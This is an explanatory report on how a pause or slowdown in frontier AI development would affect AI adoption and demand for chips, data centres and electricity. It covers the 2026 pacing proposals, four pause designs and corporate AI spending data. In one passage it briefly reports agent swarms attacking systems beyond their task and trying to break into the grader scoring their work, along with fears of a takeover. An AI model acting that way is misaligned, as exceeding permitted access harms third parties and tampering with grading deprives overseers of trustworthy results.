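# How a pause in frontier AI development would affect AI adoption and the demand for chips and electricity

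## What a pause would stop and what would carry on

A pause in frontier AI development, or frontier pause, is a halt to making AI models more capable than the best existing ones. It may last for a set period or have no end date, and existing models stay in use. People usually propose a pause for safety reasons, but it would also have economic consequences. The main questions are whether firms and households would keep adopting AI while the best models stopped improving, and what would happen to demand for chips, data centres and electricity. These became practical questions in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress and AI-related shares fell.

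### Training a model and running it

When a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, chips in a data centre run a finished model to produce the text. This is called inference, or serving. Every request requires it, so the computing power it takes grows with the number of users and the size of the jobs they hand over. Drafting a letter takes seconds, but an agent, meaning a model that works through a long task on its own, may run for hours.

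The model that wrote her letter came out of training, the computation that produces or improves a model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Later stages train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The developer pays for this training once per model, however many people use it. Its researchers also do many small training runs to try a new method or compare two sets of data, and most of these never lead to a product. Research compute is the computing power used for all of these runs, including the final one, but not the computing power used to answer tenants.

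David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), an article on how to stop AI development, that current AI chips can train or run any model. A company that stopped training could therefore use its chips for other work. Whether there would be enough of that work is a large part of the dispute about hardware.

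A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A deployed model is one that people and organisations are using, and it may be months behind the frontier, or smaller and cheaper by design. In late 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, slowed its frontier work without withdrawing any deployed models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company put off the pretraining of its next model, held back the general release of new frontier models and limited its own staff's use of one of them until it had done more testing. Customers kept every model they already had, including two that were only weeks old, so a business with Claude built into its software would have noticed no change.

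### The call of September 2026

People had been discussing a slowdown for some months. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option", as Quartz (2026) reported. In July 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

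Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He thought progress had sped up drastically because, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also persuaded by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

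He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
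2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

None of this amounts to a frontier pause. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," Amodei wrote, and he expected that progress would still seem fast. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because people could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He now wanted perhaps "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Customers would still get better models, but later than they otherwise would.

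Rival executives answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators and said companies also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". His position is consistent only if the spread of AI does not depend on the pace of the frontier. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of its chips to this industry, disagreed with the call to slow down.

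US President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed his refusal to rivalry with China and noted that Congress was divided and inactive. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the American companies of fearmongering, and White reported that China had no plans to slow down.

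Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signers accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

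The more concrete changes came from Anthropic. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", outlined a law for frontier companies and listed what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved.

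Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wanted the industry to stop, thought the offer close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found 14 days of waiting absurdly short for the danger that Amodei himself had described. A reader of the forum LessWrong, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use the time and computing power for the later stages of training. Nobody outside the company can tell, but a delay in one training run need not leave any chips idle if they can be used for other work. Anthropic has also said that its smaller-scale research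 continues and will make up part of the lost time.

The events of autumn 2026 are a poor test of what a pause would do, because one company has delayed one stage of work on one model, weeks after releasing new models to its customers.

### Four designs

Much of the disagreement about the effects of a pause arises because people have different kinds of pause in mind. Four designs cover most of them.

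**Pacing** slows improvement but lets training continue. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), by the commentator Michael Parekh, summarizes Amodei's outline for a pacing law. Under this outline, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Government or licensed outside testers could block a model's training as well as its release, and a company could not pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would still have strong reasons to buy chips for research, though they might want them somewhat later.

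**A ban on training above the present frontier** is a frontier pause in the literal sense. Amodei's thresholds would become such a ban if no company met them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. All work below the frontier would stay legal, including fine-tuning (a short extra round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular job) and building smaller models that do the same work for less money. Companies behind the leader could even keep training until they caught up. Amodei estimates that the American leaders are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so catching up would take a fair amount of training, which would use chips.

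It is hard to decide what a pause should limit. If the law limits the computing power used in a training run, developers can still find better methods and get a better model from the same amount. If it limits what a model can do, someone has to test for that, and fine-tuning or new software may push an old model past the limit. For example, software that lets a model run its own code, read the error and try again can finish jobs that the model cannot finish alone. Some progress would therefore continue under either limit, which would help adoption by letting products improve during the pause.

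**A ban that also covers research into cheaper models** would close the largest of these leaks. The case for it is that efficiency and capability are hard to separate, because a method that produces today's best model with a tenth of the computing power will probably produce a better one with the full amount. This design would also hold adoption back the most. Users would keep the existing models, but the cost of using them could fall only through better chips, better software for serving requests or thinner profit margins. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as forbidden research, for example when a hospital adapts a model to its own records.

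**Limits on the chips themselves** restrict what the hardware can do, so they depend less on developers' good behaviour. Krueger's version, which he and a team of 26 researchers call a "hardwired" pause, would end the production of chips that can train models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Nobody could use these to advance the frontier, even by stealing or smuggling them. Krueger says this answers the objection that a rival country would carry on in secret, since that country would have to hide a great many old chips or make new ones undetected. His team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. The argument depends heavily on that figure, because every chip already in a data centre can still train models.

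The table shows what could continue under each design. The entries for the two bans depend on details that legislators would have to settle.

| | Pacing | Ban on training above the frontier | Ban that also covers cheaper models | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, below the line | Only if the law exempts it | Not on the new chips |
| New software around models | Yes | Yes, unless it carries a model over the line | Yes, with the same limit | Yes |
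| Cost reduction | Yes | Yes | Only through chips, serving software and margins | Mostly through chips and serving software |
| Inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for approved models |
| Chip purchases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only of the new type |

Every design in the table allows inference to continue and lets people buy chips of some kind to serve users. If purchases fell, it would be because buyers wanted fewer chips, except perhaps during a changeover to inference-only designs, when factories might not be able to supply enough of them. The changeover could also raise orders for a while, since Krueger wants the new chips to replace the old ones.

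### Data-centre moratoriums and limits on use

A frontier pause would work in nearly the opposite way to a moratorium on building data centres, though people often confuse the two. Voters in many American towns supported such a moratorium in November 2026. It leaves training legal but limits the space and power available for all computing, so a developer with a fixed number of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its present customers. It might well choose the next model. A frontier pause rules out training that model, which frees chips for customers. Krueger, who would like AI development to stop, says a moratorium on new data centres "isn't enough".

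Unlike a pause in frontier development, limits on the use of AI apply to old models as much as to new ones. Examples are rules that keep chatbots out of classrooms or require a human to decide on loan applications. Such rules reduce adoption directly and have no immediate effect on what developers train.

Holding back a release, as Anthropic has been doing, falls somewhere in between. The developer may keep training while the public waits for the result. Customers get no better model, just as in a frontier pause, but chipmakers may see no change in demand.

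### Two questions

A pause could affect AI adoption and hardware demand differently. Suppose a government banned all training above the current frontier. A law firm that had just given its clerks access to Claude would keep it, and might extend it to three more offices over the following year. Anthropic would have chips it had planned to use for the next training run. It could use them to serve more law firms or train smaller models, or it could order fewer chips the year after. If it ordered fewer, demand for chips would fall while the use of AI grew.

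AI adoption could also slow while demand for chips remained high. Firms might put off AI projects because current models were not quite reliable enough and no better ones were coming, and chip factories might stay busy making inference-only chips to replace training chips.

Whether adoption continues depends on what deployed models can already do for paying customers and how quickly organisations can change the way they work to benefit. Hardware demand depends on adoption, but also on how much computing power now goes into research, how quickly inference could use that power instead, and how much the companies ordering chips years ahead were counting on models not yet trained.

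## Three answers and the arguments for them

Commentators disagree about what would happen if frontier progress slowed or stopped. Some expect AI use and hardware demand to keep growing, some expect firms to keep adopting AI while data centre construction falls, and some expect both to slow. Most were writing about topics related to a pause, such as slower improvement, a shortage of data centres, or the returns on AI investment in general, so their arguments may not all hold if the best models stopped improving altogether.

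### Use and hardware demand both hold up

The case for expecting growth in both has four premises:

1. Existing models can do much more than their users have so far got from them.
2. Getting more out of them takes a great deal of inference, because agents need far more of it than chatbots do.
3. A fairly small number of skilled users is enough to create this demand.
4. Computing power is already scarce, so customers are waiting for any that training releases.

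If all four are true, a pause moves chips from training to serving, and companies still have reason to buy more.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has argued for all three answers at one time or another. He used to think AI spending was a bubble, meaning investors were spending more than the technology would earn back. He changed his mind in March 2026, and Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) gives his reasons. His argument begins with a short history of how much inference AI models have needed to produce an answer.

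The first ChatGPT, released in November 2022, sent users whatever the model produced. Training it took a lot of computing power, but answering a question took little. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem and checks its steps before it answers. It generates this working as text, so each answer takes more computing power. The answers were also better, so people asked for more of them. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to finish programming jobs correctly on their own, including some that took hours.

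These two products are agents, which need a model and a harness, the software that directs the model. If a bookkeeper asks for a program that matches invoices to bank payments, the harness passes her request to the model, runs the code the model writes, returns any error message to the model and repeats this until the program works. Her single request may run the model dozens of times. The harness also needs computing power, mostly from ordinary processors, so agents add to the demand for those as well as for AI chips.

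Thompson's third premise, the least familiar, is that a few energetic people in each company could use an enormous amount of computing power while their colleagues carried on as before, because one person can direct many agents at once. Demand could therefore be high even though far more people use chatbots than agents and, he thinks, most people don't use even chatbots as much as they should. He also expects companies to pay for agents more readily than consumers will, because companies already pay for the labour that agents would save. Companies that hold back will face smaller rivals that have used AI from the start and have lower costs, and they will have to respond whether or not a better model comes out next year.

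If he is right, though, hardware demand could grow without AI spreading widely. *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26* (2026), a collection of notes on AI and software, makes fun of any plan for mass adoption whose first step is to "be Simon Willison", a programmer known for his skill with these tools. A few thousand programmers like Willison might keep a data centre busy, but they would not change how hospitals or building firms work.

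In September, Thompson's *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) applied his argument to the call for pacing. He argued that models had improved so quickly that several "overhangs" had built up, and that slower improvement would reduce them. The most important for adoption is the capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what users have so far got from them. Thompson's own experience is an example. After he took up programming with agents, he started several software projects within a few months and finished only a few. The possibilities seemed endless to him, but he presumably had too little time to pursue them all.

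The overhang grows when models improve faster than people learn to use them, and shrinks when improvement slows while people keep learning. AI companies can then sell more of their existing products. Thompson thought this would help frontier companies, although he believed that Amodei's concern about safety was sincere. A week earlier he had called the proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI", so he had little reason to exaggerate its commercial advantages.

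Venkatesh Rao went further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) and suggested that slower progress could speed things up. The title is a deliberate paradox, since accelerationists want technology to advance as quickly as possible. Rao summed up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying which means that people who move deliberately make fewer mistakes and finish sooner.

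The argument fits some organisations. A hospital, for example, might spend six months testing whether a model can safely summarise patient records, and the developer might replace the model in the fifth month. If the best models stayed the same for two years, the hospital could test once and then train its staff. O'Reilly Media, which published Rao's essay, sells technical training to companies, so it would gain if they put more effort into using what they have.

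AI companies have begun to act as if adoption takes more than better models. In May 2026 Thompson noted that OpenAI was forming a separate company to deploy AI, and that its rivals were close to doing the same. He took this as a sign that managers would have to introduce AI from the top down. Deployment work could continue through a pause, and might get more attention during one.

Quick adoption also has a precedent in the World Wide Web. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says the web became a household name quickly because people already owned the equipment to use it. Offices and homes had computers, many with modems for e-mail or the online service AOL. AI has a similar advantage, since chatbots reach users through phones and office software they already have. But handing a claims department to AI agents requires a firm to change how it works much more than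 reading web pages did.

The fourth premise, scarcity, connects adoption to hardware. Thompson reported in March that every hyperscaler (one of the few companies that build and rent out data centres on the largest scale) said demand for computing power exceeded supply. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how Google, for example, has to balance its cloud customers, its consumer products and its investment in Anthropic. A chip that serves one of them is not available to the others. If training needed fewer chips, some other part of the business would therefore want them.

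Investors reasoned similarly when Amodei's essay came out. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), a Bloomberg story from the Sunday after, reported that market watchers expected chipmakers' shares to fall at first but probably recover, since demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply. They made this forecast before the markets had opened, and they were responding to a few executives asking for slower progress, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect from a law that stopped frontier training.

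The scarcity premise also has a gap. Today's demand for computing power includes demand from training and research. Even if other customers are waiting for capacity, they might not use all of what would be freed if training and research stopped. Whether they would depends on how much of their demand is currently unmet.

A second weakness is specific to Thompson's argument. In March he gave three reasons why AI was not a bubble. One was that exponential increases in computing power were fixing the flaws of language models, and a frontier pause would stop much of that progress. His other two reasons, that demand no longer depends on many skilled users and that agents bring in revenue as well as cutting costs, would still hold. He also argued that agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 more because of changes to Claude Code's harness, the software around the model, than because of the new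 model itself. If he is right, developers could still make large gains during a pause by improving that software.

Several people who say this have money at stake. Satya Nadella, who wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI while outsiders evaluated the frontier, runs a company that rents out data centres and sells AI software. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not concerned enough to delay the sale. A company in that position would like investors to believe that its revenue can grow while progress slows, and that may be true. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the slowdown, which suggests that at least one large seller of chips did not expect to benefit from it, though he may have had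 other reasons.

### Adoption holds up but the build-out shrinks

One can agree that existing models are underused and still expect chip orders to fall. Shortly after the local votes against data centres in November 2026, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argued in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking vast amounts of computing power to train new models, each hoping for a permanent lead over the other, and that this was probably "a fool's errand". They thought slower growth in data centres would give the companies an opportunity to abandon the race and work on useful applications.

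MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thought the political backlash might save companies "from themselves". Suppose the industry can support 100 new data centres, but enthusiasm leads companies to plan 1,000. By blocking the other 900, opponents would keep the companies from overbuilding.

MacCarthy and Klaus describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. This could explain why sensible companies would build so much. In an invented example, two AI companies each earn $50 billion a year from customers, before training costs. A new model costs $20 billion to train. If only one company has a new model, it takes $30 billion of business from the other. The table shows one company's earnings after training costs, in billions of dollars.

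| | Rival trains a new model | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains a new model | 30 | 60 |
| Company does not | 20 | 50 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $10 billion more by training. The rival faces the same figures, so both train, and each is left with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if neither trained. Customers spend $100 billion in all four cases, so the race adds $40 billion to spending on training without increasing total sales.

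A frontier pause that bound both companies would leave each of them $20 billion better off. Chip sellers would lose orders unless the companies had another use for the hardware. MacCarthy and Klaus expect roughly the same from a shortage of data centres, which would make training more expensive and a rival less likely to win customers with a better model. The companies could then spend less on training and concentrate on inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case".

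The result depends on the assumption that a better model only moves customers from one company to the other. If new models also brought each company $30 billion a year from new uses, both could train and earn $60 billion, more than the $50 billion they would earn by stopping. So the argument also depends on the premise that most customers have little use for better models.

MacCarthy and Klaus argue that existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses, and they mention that spending on Anthropic's largest and most expensive model had levelled off at a small share of the revenue from its tools. Clayton Christensen, who studied how established companies lose their markets, called this situation "overshooting". As Selland (2026) explains in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, a market leader overshoots when it supplies more performance than mainstream customers can use.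 Customers then stop paying for further improvement and choose by price or convenience. For example, someone who uses a laptop for e-mail will not pay much for a processor twice as fast.

Selland looked for overshooting on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to about 400 models, and found that most of the traffic went to cheap ones. *Bits and Bobs 4/27/26* calls current models "ludicrously over-capable for most applications" and gives the example of Overcast, a podcast app that runs its AI on 50 Mac Minis, which are small desktop computers. If many businesses are like Overcast, adoption could grow a lot without filling the data centres that AI developers had planned for training.

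A company may also find it hard to keep customers by having the best model. Thompson's March article quotes the analyst Horace Dediu, who argued that models were fast becoming interchangeable. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that he said had spent $6 million on a model that matched systems costing $100 million. Thompson replied that agents had changed this, because an agent works best when one company designs both the model and the harness. By September he was less sure. He had built his own harness, with difficulty, and Nadella had told him that Microsoft's harness would work with models from several companies. A company gains less from a short lead when customers can easily change models.

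None of this shows how fast adoption will go. On that question, MacCarthy and Klaus draw on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", a category that includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main difficulty is fitting AI into business processes and changing those processes to benefit from it, which will take decades. Better methods have to be turned into useful products, which people then have to adopt, so methods can improve very fast while adoption remains slow.

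The standard example is the electric motor. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some coal but changed little else. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the machines to follow the order of the work. That required new buildings and people who knew how to run them, so a better motor would not have saved much time.

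If AI is like this, a pause of a year or two would hardly affect adoption. A bank that needs five years to reorganise its lending around AI would spend those years working on its records, rules and staff, and the model it had in the first year might be good enough for most of that time. The prospect for hardware is worse, because chips bought in 2026 will be out of date long before a decades-long restructuring is complete. A company that builds now to meet demand in 2040 is therefore building too early.

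Michael Spence, who won a Nobel prize in economics, reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by looking at investment. He expects AI's effect on productivity to follow a J-curve. At first, firms and governments spend heavily on infrastructure, software, data and training, which holds productivity down. Productivity then rises as the benefits arrive. Optimists expect a steep rise and pessimists a bust, and Spence thinks that which of them is right "will depend far more on diffusion than development", where diffusion means the spread of a technology through firms and households.

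He finds that adoption has been uneven so far, with health care and construction lagging behind technology, finance and professional services, which employ far fewer people. He doubts that private companies alone can fix this, because the obstacles include scattered data, missing skills and regulation. A better model would do little about any of these. He sees the quickest route to adoption in software that firms already use, as suppliers such as Adobe and Salesforce build AI into their products. They could also do this during a pause.

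Spence did not predict that construction would shrink, and part of his argument suggests it could grow. He lists reliable electricity and computing capacity among the things a country needs before AI can spread widely. If AI spreads to the sectors and countries that are now behind, somebody will have to supply them with both.

The weak point in this argument is adoption. MacCarthy and Klaus concede that concentrating on inference may not work as a business. Companies have become more cautious about letting employees use AI freely. They are moving from expensive models to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to software that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it. Goldman Sachs has barred staff who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, cost and productivity. If such restrictions became common, AI use would grow slowly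 with or without a pause.

MacCarthy and Klaus were also writing about a shortage of data centres, which limits the computing power available to customers. A pause would instead increase that computing power and make any glut larger.

### Both slow

Some opponents of a pause compare it to stopping electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity, they say, so a halt would have held back nearly everything else. They expect other technologies to depend on AI in the same way. In simple models of economic growth, AI that can substitute for human labour raises the growth rate tenfold or more. AI would then account for nearly all improvement in living standards, and a pause would stop that improvement.

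The comparison is less direct than it looks, because a frontier pause would leave existing models running. The closest equivalent in 1880 would have been a ban on electrical equipment better than the best then in use, which would have done great harm. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York, which opened in 1882, could supply customers only within about a mile. The transformers that made it cheap to send power over long distances, and a practical motor that ran on alternating current, came later in the decade. Factories could not have reorganised around electric motors without these improvements. In 1920 the same ban would have done much less harm, since factory owners still had years of rearranging to do with equipment they could already buy.

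The example of the electric motor therefore supports opposite conclusions depending on the date, and the disagreement is about whether AI today is more like the motor in 1880 or in 1920. Those who think it is still early can argue from three premises.

**New capabilities create new uses.** Thompson's own history is good evidence for this. If governments had imposed a pause in the summer of 2024, just before o1, the agents that now use so much inference would have arrived late or not at all, because the models of the time seldom checked their own work. Better harnesses could have made up some of the difference, though probably not all of it. Yet users would still have had plenty to learn about the chatbots they had, and an observer could have pointed to a large capability overhang. By the same reasoning, most of the demand in 2028 may come from uses that nobody can yet name.

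The more people expect from future AI, the more this matters. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes beliefs common among people who work on AI and its safety. They expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and they expect this to lead quickly to systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, but on this account such systems would do so very soon after they arrived, perhaps bringing a century of technological progress in ten years. Anyone who believes this must think today's uses are a tiny part of what is coming, and would also doubt the normal-technology thesis, because a machine that can do a manager's job might also be able to reorganise the firm.

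**Frontier research also produces cheap models.** A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model costs much less to run and keeps a good part of the large one's ability. Many methods that developers invent for frontier models also make ordinary models cheaper to build and run. So a firm that uses only cheap models still benefits from frontier research a year or so later, and its bills might fall more slowly if that research stopped.

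This weakens the argument from overshooting, because a customer who has no use for the best model may still depend on somebody having built it. The customer would lose less if the pause allowed research into cheaper models, since developers could then spend years distilling the best models they already had.

**Investment rests on expected improvement.** Companies order chips and start data centres years before they can know what customers will want. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, which Thompson wrote when he still believed there was a bubble, contrasts OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in deals, mostly for infrastructure, with its reported revenue of $13 billion. With commitments about a hundred times its revenue, OpenAI was counting on a much larger business, and probably on much better models to create it. If investors stopped expecting those models, lenders could withdraw and suppliers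 could cancel their expansion plans within months, long before anyone had measured a change in the use of AI.

A fall in investment could then slow adoption too. AI companies that had trouble raising money might charge more, or stop serving customers at a loss. Firms would have fewer new products to try, and managers who had approved AI projects because the technology was improving fast might spend the money elsewhere. But firms that had been waiting for better models might start using the existing ones.

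These premises come from different people, and it is hard to find anyone who defends them all. Amodei is perhaps the closest among developers. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and that not building it would deprive people of those benefits or leave the benefits to authoritarian governments. In November he gave AI's benefits as one of his reasons for opposing a pause. His company sells access to frontier models, so he would lose from a pause. But his argument is about benefits people would miss in future, and he has not shown that a law firm would use Claude less next year because no better version was coming.

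Others accept that AI will drive economic growth but deny that a pause would prevent it. One argument is that if general models stopped improving in 2027, engineers could still adapt them to robots and mass-produce the robots, and this alone might lift growth above five percent a year. Sceptics find that far too optimistic. They add that training robots takes a lot of computing power, some of it to simulate situations a robot might meet. A pause that limited chips would therefore slow progress in robotics too, though less than in language models, because a shortage of data holds robot builders back more than a shortage of chips.

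### Where the evidence can decide

The three positions differ less about a short pause than about a long one, because a capability overhang runs out once users have learned to do everything that existing models allow. Amodei has spoken of gaining a year or two. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued on behalf of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Over that long a period, Thompson could be right about the first year but wrong about later ones.

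For a pause of a given length and design, the disagreement is about questions of fact. The table lists these questions and the answers that would favour each position.

| Question | Both hold up | Adoption holds up, build-out shrinks | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models do organisations pay for? | Strong models, including ones some months old | Mostly cheap models, well behind the frontier | The newest models, soon after release |
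| How quickly do existing models produce value in firms? | Quickly enough to keep sales growing | Slowly but steadily, as firms reorganise | Slowly, with most gains arriving alongside better models |
| What does each year of better models add? | Less than learning to use the present ones | Little for most businesses | New kinds of work, and lower prices for the old |
| Would serving use the computing power freed from training? | Nearly all of it, and soon | Only part of it | Little of it |
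| What would happen to orders for chips and memory? | They would keep growing | They would fall as the training race ended | They would fall further, as inference stopped growing too |
| What would happen to data centres and electricity demand? | New sites would fill with inference | Developers would cancel sites meant for training | Developers would cancel sites of both kinds |
| What do the prices of AI companies assume? | Growing sales of models much like today's | More computing power than customers will pay for | Models far better than today's |
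| How did shares move on news of slower progress? | They fell briefly and recovered | Chipmakers fell more than companies that sell or use AI | Both groups fell and stayed down |

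## Which models organisations pay for

The claim that most organisations do not need frontier models relies heavily on one set of payment records. These come from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses, and publishes monthly figures on its customers' AI spending. In August 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), a *Financial Times* article, used these figures to report that Fable 5, then Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, accounted for only about 11 percent of companies' spending on Anthropic's tools. Fable 5 had come out more than two months earlier, and its share had stopped growing. Until then, companies had usually moved to the most powerful model they could get.

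"Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," Hammond was told by Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic. If he is right, a frontier pause would withhold models that few customers buy. The records support his claim for Fable 5 itself, but most of the money goes to the models just below it, nearly all of which are only months old.

### Fable 5's share

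Ramp's main index uses card and bill payments by about 70,000 US businesses (more than 85,000 by the autumn), and counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. A card payment to Anthropic does not show which model the customer used, so Ramp works out spending on each model from a separate product that helps companies manage what they spend on tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers charge for their models. This product records how many tokens a company uses each day. The 11 percent therefore covers only the users of this product, not all 70,000 companies. Ramp says these users are slightly more technical than its other customers, so Fable 5's true share is probably lower.

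Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that over about a month, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, made up 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of the spending. Sol cost about half as much as Fable 5, which suggests that businesses will buy a company's best model when the price is low enough.

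A more detailed breakdown for July seems inconsistent with the 11 percent figure. Simon Willison copied it into his weblog (Willison (2026), which has the same title as Hammond's article). Anthropic sells models in four sizes, from Haiku (the smallest) through Sonnet and Opus to Fable (the largest), and a higher number means a newer version. The last column below recalculates each share as a percentage of the total for the ten models listed.

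| Model | Published share of spending, July 2026 (%) | Share of the listed total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 44.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| Fable 5 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Opus 5 (from 24 July) | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The published shares add up to 63 percent. Willison describes them as shares of spending on Anthropic's models, but they are more likely shares of spending on every company's models, with most of the other 37 percent going to OpenAI. Ramp's other figures fit this explanation. It reports that Fable 5 brought in about 75 percent as much as Sol in July. If Fable 5 was 11.4 percent of Anthropic's total and Sol was 23 percent of OpenAI's, businesses spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. That gives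 Anthropic 60 percent of the two companies' combined total, close to the 63 percent in the table.

So Fable 5 probably accounted for 8 percent of spending on all models and between 11 and 13 percent of spending on Anthropic's models. The small remaining difference could come from slightly different dates or from Anthropic models too minor to be listed.

These customers instead spent most of their money on Opus, the second-largest size. Its five versions accounted for about 65 percent of the spending listed in the table, and Haiku, the cheapest model, for less than 2 percent.

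### Figures since the summer

Later figures show the same preference for strong models. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reported that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent. Astra is the name of OpenAI's newer top models. Kharazian calls all four frontier models, which is a generous use of the term because it includes every Opus model as well as the more expensive Fable.

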